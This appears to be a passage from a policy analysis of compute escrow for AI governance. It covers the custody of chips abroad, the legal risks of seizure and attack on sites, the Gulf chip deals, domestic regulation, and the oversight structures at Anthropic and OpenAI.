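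Richardson and colleagues examined 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects by number but 48% by investment value, and 56% by value among projects that reportedly involved AI. The researchers couldn't identify an operator for another 36% of the total value, so the American share by value could be between 48% and 84%. The data ends in 2024, and investment is a rough proxy for compute.

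The choice of operator for escrowed chips could defeat the purpose of choosing a particular host country. Suppose the United States deposits chips in a third country and an American cloud company runs them. If the host declares a breach and orders the company to shut the chips down, the US government can order it to keep them running or to wipe them. Richardson and colleagues point out that a legal claim gives a government control only if it can enforce the claim or the company cooperates. In this case, both governments have a means of enforcement, since the host can send police to cut the power and the United States can act against the company's executives.

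An operator from a neutral country would avoid this conflict, but few are large enough. In the dataset, foreign operators from outside the United States and China ran 12% of the projects but accounted for a negligible share of the value.

### Whether a host could seize the site

International law generally lets a state take foreign-owned property on its territory if it acts for a public purpose, doesn't discriminate and pays compensation. Many investment treaties let the owner challenge a seizure before international arbitrators, but the arbitrators usually award money, often years later, which would be little help to a depositor that needed its chips this month.

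Diplomatic law offers more protection. Under the Vienna Convention of 1961, the host may not enter an embassy without permission or seize its property. But the convention covers premises that a state uses for its diplomatic mission, which would not include a building full of chips training commercial models. State immunity usually stops a host's courts from seizing a foreign government's property if that government uses it for non-commercial purposes, but it would not protect chips that belong to Amazon.

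Two governments can give a site special legal status by treaty. Estonia keeps backups of important government data in a Luxembourg data centre, and a 2017 agreement between the two countries makes that space inviolable, much like an embassy. An escrow would need a different arrangement, because a host that could never enter the building or touch the chips could never confiscate them, and the depositor would have nothing at stake. The treaty would have to protect the custodian instead, by barring everyone else from interfering with the site and letting the custodian act once a panel had found a breach.

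The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a Swiss-based bank for central banks, has protection of this kind. Its founding agreements of 1930 make its property and the deposits in its care immune from seizure in peace and war. In March 1939, after German troops occupied Prague, officials of the Czechoslovak central bank, under German pressure, told the BIS to transfer about 23 tonnes of gold to the German central bank's account. The BIS made the transfer, and the immunity did not prevent it because the BIS was following the depositor's formal instructions. An escrow agreement would need a rule for instructions that a depositor gives under duress.

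Treaty protection also depends on the host country respecting it. Iran had accepted the Vienna Convention when militants took the US embassy in Tehran in November 1979. The International Court of Justice ordered Iran to release the hostages, but they remained captive until January 1981.

### Attacks on the building

Even a loyal host may be unable to protect the chips. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes Iranian drone strikes on 1 March 2026 that damaged three Amazon data centre facilities in the Middle East and cut off power. Water from the fire-suppression systems did further harm. Iranian state media said that Iran had targeted the facility in Bahrain because it supported American military and intelligence operations.

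Brookings concludes that no agreement with a host can guarantee a site's physical safety. Governments can build underground, jam drones or install air defences, but these measures are expensive and may fail against a long campaign of cheap drone attacks. An attacker can also destroy the transformers or cooling equipment the chips depend on, without hitting the chips.

If an outsider's attack destroyed the chips in escrow, a depositor that had kept its promise would have nothing left at the site to lose by breaking it. The agreement would therefore have to specify who replaces the chips. Requiring the depositor to replace them would make it pay for damage from other countries' wars, but if nobody had to, an enemy of either side could end the guarantee by destroying the chips.

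Spreading the deposit over several sites helps only if one war can't reach them all. Suppose each site has a 5% chance of destruction every year. A single site then has a 40% chance of being lost within ten years:

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

If each of five sites has a 40% chance of being lost, and the dangers they face are unrelated, the chance of losing all five is $0.40^5$, or about 1%. But the Amazon facilities shared a danger, and one set of strikes damaged three of them.

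### American chips in the Gulf

The closest existing practice to holding chips abroad under conditions is building AI data centres in the UAE and Saudi Arabia with American approval. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025) compares four such projects. Two involve G42, an AI company aligned with the UAE government, and two involve HUMAIN, which is owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund.

| Project | Who runs the computing | Oversight as of October 2025 |
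| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft and G42 | Microsoft runs its cloud inside G42's buildings | A binding agreement between the companies and a joint compliance committee |
| Stargate UAE | American firms would run the AI systems in G42's buildings | A partnership between the two governments, with details unsettled |
| Amazon and HUMAIN | Amazon would run the cloud, and HUMAIN its own models | No published security agreement |
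| Nvidia and HUMAIN | HUMAIN | No published security agreement |

The Microsoft agreement goes furthest, with financial penalties and arbitration in London, so Microsoft would not depend on the UAE's courts. The companies have not published the text.

None of these projects is an escrow, because the United States makes no promise that it would lose chips for breaking, and no independent custodian decides whether anyone has complied. The Gulf companies do promise the United States that they will keep the technology out of Chinese hands. If they break that promise, the United States can revoke export licences, which Chavez describes as expensive, politically damaging and likely to happen only after the harm is done. Revoking a licence can stop further shipments, but chips already delivered may continue to run.

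Even the existing conditions may weaken as the sites grow. Chavez imagines an operator that starts with 100,000 licensed chips, then adds a few thousand more, extra cooling and another building. Each change looks minor, but the operator eventually has a site that no American official has assessed as a whole. In July 2026 the US Commerce Department made such assessments even less frequent by letting the UAE government and approved Emirati companies buy AI chips without an individual licence for each purchase. Yu (2026) notes in *The AI Race Beyond Chips* that the department linked this easier access to Emirati investment in American AI infrastructure.

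The Gulf projects could still give a host some of a custodian's power without the rules. Under a preliminary agreement described by Chavez, the UAE might receive up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, of which 400,000 would go to American companies operating there. If American AI came to depend on these chips, the UAE could threaten to interrupt their use in any dispute. Under an escrow, the host would make only one promise and could breach it in only one way. Brookings warns that the UAE's leverage would be difficult to undo because moving data centres is expensive.

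A host that owns the building still can't see much of what happens inside. Yu argues that a government that can't audit the computing on its territory can't enforce any promise about it. Audit rights are mostly set in private financing and operating contracts, so a host that wanted to serve as an escrow custodian would have to negotiate them before the chips arrived.

### A regulator that withholds compute at home

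Within one country, the custodian could be a regulator, and domestic courts could review its decisions. An American regulator would need authority from Congress to withhold a company's compute. It would normally also have to give the company notice and a hearing beforehand. In an emergency it could act first, but it would then have to give the company a prompt chance to object.

The form of custody affects whether the government has to compensate the owner. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government owes compensation when it physically takes personal property, much as it does when it takes land. A rule that only restricts how owners use their property usually requires no payment unless the burden is severe. A law that made companies hand over chips would therefore be easier to challenge than one that left the chips in place and required a licence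 to run them.

The regulator would also have to collect information that companies want to keep secret. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, ask who would do the checking and how they would protect trade secrets. They suggest limiting what a chip reports, for example to whether a training run has passed a threshold. They also cite the 2016 dispute over whether the FBI could force Apple to help unlock a terrorism suspect's iPhone. The FBI paid someone else to break into the phone before the court ruled, so the case did not settle how far the government can compel such help.

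A company could avoid some of these limits by agreeing to an escrow in a contract. But American courts generally refuse to enforce a penalty that is far out of proportion to the harm a breach would cause, so a clause that forfeited $10 billion of chips for a late safety report would probably fail. Some AI companies also borrow against their chips, so a lender may have the first claim on them.

Recent disputes show how a government might misuse custody. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, an investor page, lists an August 2026 federal ruling that the Department of War unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic by treating it as a supply-chain risk. The court restrained the government in that case, but a company whose chips were off could have lost its business while waiting for the ruling. According to Inc. Russia (2026), citing The Information, the government had restricted Anthropic's exports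 that June because of possible vulnerabilities in its Fable model, and the company temporarily closed access to the model.

### Whether trustees restrain Anthropic

Two leading AI companies are already accountable, at least formally, to bodies whose purpose is not profit. These cases offer some evidence of what a trustee's duty can achieve.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with a public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. In 2023 it added the Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original design, in which trustees hold a special class of shares, Class T, that lets them elect a growing number of directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the arrangements insulate the five trustees from any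 financial interest in the company. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

If Anthropic's managers wanted to release a model that the trustees thought was dangerous, the trustees could replace directors, who could then overrule or dismiss the chief executive. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, says the trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" the Class T directors, who make up a majority of the board. The trustees can't veto the release or dismiss the chief executive themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains.

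The word "generally" may be important. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, an aggregator's summary of a news report, the trust alone chooses only three of the seven directors. Other shareholders elect three more, and the founders control 50.1% of those votes. The trust nominates the seventh, but a board committee that the founders are likely to control must approve that director's appointment or removal. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the company's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on the nominating committee. If this account is right, the trustees can't be sure of winning a vote that the founders oppose.

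The trust has used its power to choose directors, but it is not publicly known to have removed one or to have stopped a release. It was also slow to fill a crucial seat. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, says that a director elected by the trust resigned in May 2026 and that the seat was still empty on 7 October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three others, and the chief executive could break a tie. The trust also did not prevent Anthropic from dropping, in February 2026, its pledge to pause development. The trustees may have agreed with that decision, so it is weak evidence that they were powerless.

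An earlier critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust under terms that Anthropic had not published. loops found no such power in the company's charter as it stood in October 2026, but thought the trust's agreement, which was still unpublished, probably contained one. The charter gives the trustees advance notice of certain actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, which would allow them to intervene through the board.

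The people the trust is meant to protect have little legal power over Anthropic. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue directors for failing to balance profit against the public benefit. For a listed company, $2 million of shares is enough, but someone harmed by a model can't sue this way without owning them. The law also protects directors' informed and disinterested decisions unless no sensible person would approve them. Experts interviewed for Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* said the company has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society.

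Anthropic's defenders can reply that the structure is meant to give directors leeway. The Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis told Boston 25 News that Twitter's directors could hardly refuse Elon Musk's high offer for the company, even if they thought he would run it badly. Directors of a public benefit corporation could give more weight to such doubts. The trust can also protect directors who want to put safety first, since ordinary shareholders can't vote them out. Although the structure clearly allows directors to be cautious, it is far less clear that it requires them to be.

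Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and the trust remains in place. A new trustee, the Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs, had joined the previous month (Kahn, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, 2026). The law scholar Kevin Frazier calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" in Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026). The founders helped choose the first trustees, and because trustees choose their successors, the founders' influence could last for years.

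### OpenAI's board and foundation

OpenAI's non-profit board used its strongest power on 17 November 2023, when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's compute, offered them jobs. Altman returned four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. A later review found that a breakdown in trust, rather than a concern about AI safety, had led to the dismissal.

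OpenAI's board had clear legal authority but did not control what the staff needed to continue their work elsewhere. A custodian that held the chips might have been in a stronger position, because employees can't take a data centre with them, but it would have needed to hold Microsoft's chips as well as OpenAI's.

In October 2025, OpenAI restructured its business as a public benefit corporation controlled by the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which received a 26% stake and can appoint and remove all the company's directors. Bracy (2026) explains in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that a special share, Class N, preserves this control even if the foundation sells its stake.

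The foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model even if the model meets the company's safety standards. By default, however, the chief executive decides whether a model is safe enough to release, according to Stokel-Walker. To halt a release, the committee therefore has to overrule a decision that managers have already made, and it is not publicly known to have done so.

These arrangements have an outside enforcer that Anthropic's trust seems to lack. California's attorney general negotiated the terms, and *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Department of Justice, 2025) says the terms ensure that OpenAI will use charitable assets for their intended purpose and prioritise safety. A state official who can sue over a broken commitment is a more realistic check than a member of the public with no right to do so. But attorneys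 general are elected politicians with many other duties, and they may hesitate to confront one of their state's largest companies.

Critics focus on the overlap between the two boards. *OpenAI Report Card*, a review of the first year, counts 11 foundation directors, nine of whom also sit on the company's board. The other two are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Christiano joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for adding a second director who wasn't on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that the agreement was stronger than earlier proposals, but that directors who serve on both boards might be "dazzled by the potential for profits".

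The two companies are only limited evidence that a fiduciary duty can restrain an AI developer. The duties allow directors to refuse a profitable opportunity, but neither body has publicly used its powers to stop a model for safety reasons, and outsiders can't tell whether private pressure has had any effect. A trust that held model weights or licence keys could refuse to release them, which would be simpler than replacing a board in the middle of a dispute.

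### One custodian or several

If one custodian holds everything, it can act quickly, and everyone knows whom to blame for a bad decision. But whoever bribes, threatens or replaces its leader gains control of the whole deposit. In the United States, a government agency with a single head would be especially exposed. The Supreme Court ruled in *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020) that the president could dismiss the sole director of a consumer protection agency at will, although Congress had tried to prevent this.

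Splitting a key among several custodians who must agree makes capture harder, but each additional veto also makes obstruction easier. Delay usually favours whoever benefits from the present situation. If chips run until the custodians agree to stop them, a depositor that has broken its promise can keep its chips running by winning over just enough custodians to prevent agreement. A hostile rival can use the same tactic to keep chips switched off if they need the custodians' agreement to run.

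Custodians can also compete instead of sharing a decision. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government authorise several private bodies to certify AI developers. Developers could choose whether to seek certification and from which body. Those that met the body's standards would be protected from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Ball argues that competition would help show which methods work, and that a central regulator would adapt too slowly.

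The drawback is that a developer might choose the most lenient body. Ball includes safeguards against this. Certification can still work when standards vary somewhat, but escrow probably can't, because a deposit would no longer deter a depositor that could choose its custodian or move its chips to another when a ruling went against it. Competition seems better suited to the auditors who supply evidence than to the body that holds the chips.

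A better compromise may be to keep the panel proposed earlier, with the host or key holders carrying out its rulings, and add a separate investigator. Each body would have a clear responsibility, and none could both accuse the depositor and punish it. The agreement would need to set a deadline for each stage and a default outcome if a body missed it. Otherwise, three bodies could cause as much delay as three vetoes.

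### Private, governmental or international

The arguments for a private custodian are speed and expertise. Escrow companies, banks and cloud providers already have staff and contracts, and a private firm could begin with a single developer's promise, without waiting for a treaty. But a firm can go bankrupt or sell itself to one of the parties, and its home government can give it orders. A large AI company would be a particularly dangerous choice. Inc. Russia says that Altman told OpenAI's staff in October 2026 about a scenario in which one developer grows strong enough to cut off the others' compute. He reportedly mentioned it mainly for completeness, but a company that held its competitors' chips would already have some of the power to do this.

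A government can compel a developer to take part, pay inspectors from taxes and give the developer a right of appeal. This makes it the natural custodian for domestic rules, as long as the regulator is separate from departments that buy AI or want to punish a company for political reasons. It can't credibly enforce its own promises to other countries, because it would be deciding whether to punish itself. A third country could, but it may depend on one side for trade or defence.

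An international body is the only one of the three that two rival powers could own together. A treaty could also protect it from seizure, but the immunity that keeps out the host's police often prevents injured people from suing. After peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, American courts dismissed the victims' claims because the United Nations was immune. An escrow treaty should therefore include a tribunal that can hear complaints against the custodian and order it to pay compensation for wrongful shutdowns.

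Such a body might also be set up too late. Bernabei and colleagues note that seven years passed between the first American proposals for international control of nuclear material in 1946 and the speech that began serious talks about the IAEA. Its statute then took another three years to negotiate and one more to come into force. If Nvidia's total computing power kept doubling every ten months for eleven years, it would grow more than 9,000-fold.

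Governments that need to act quickly could use existing institutions instead of first building a new international agency. The Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague, which dates from 1899, helps states set up tribunals and can help choose arbitrators when the parties disagree. Two governments could ask it to support a panel to rule on breaches, and pay a third country to guard the chips. They would still have to agree on the promise, the evidence and the size of the deposit.
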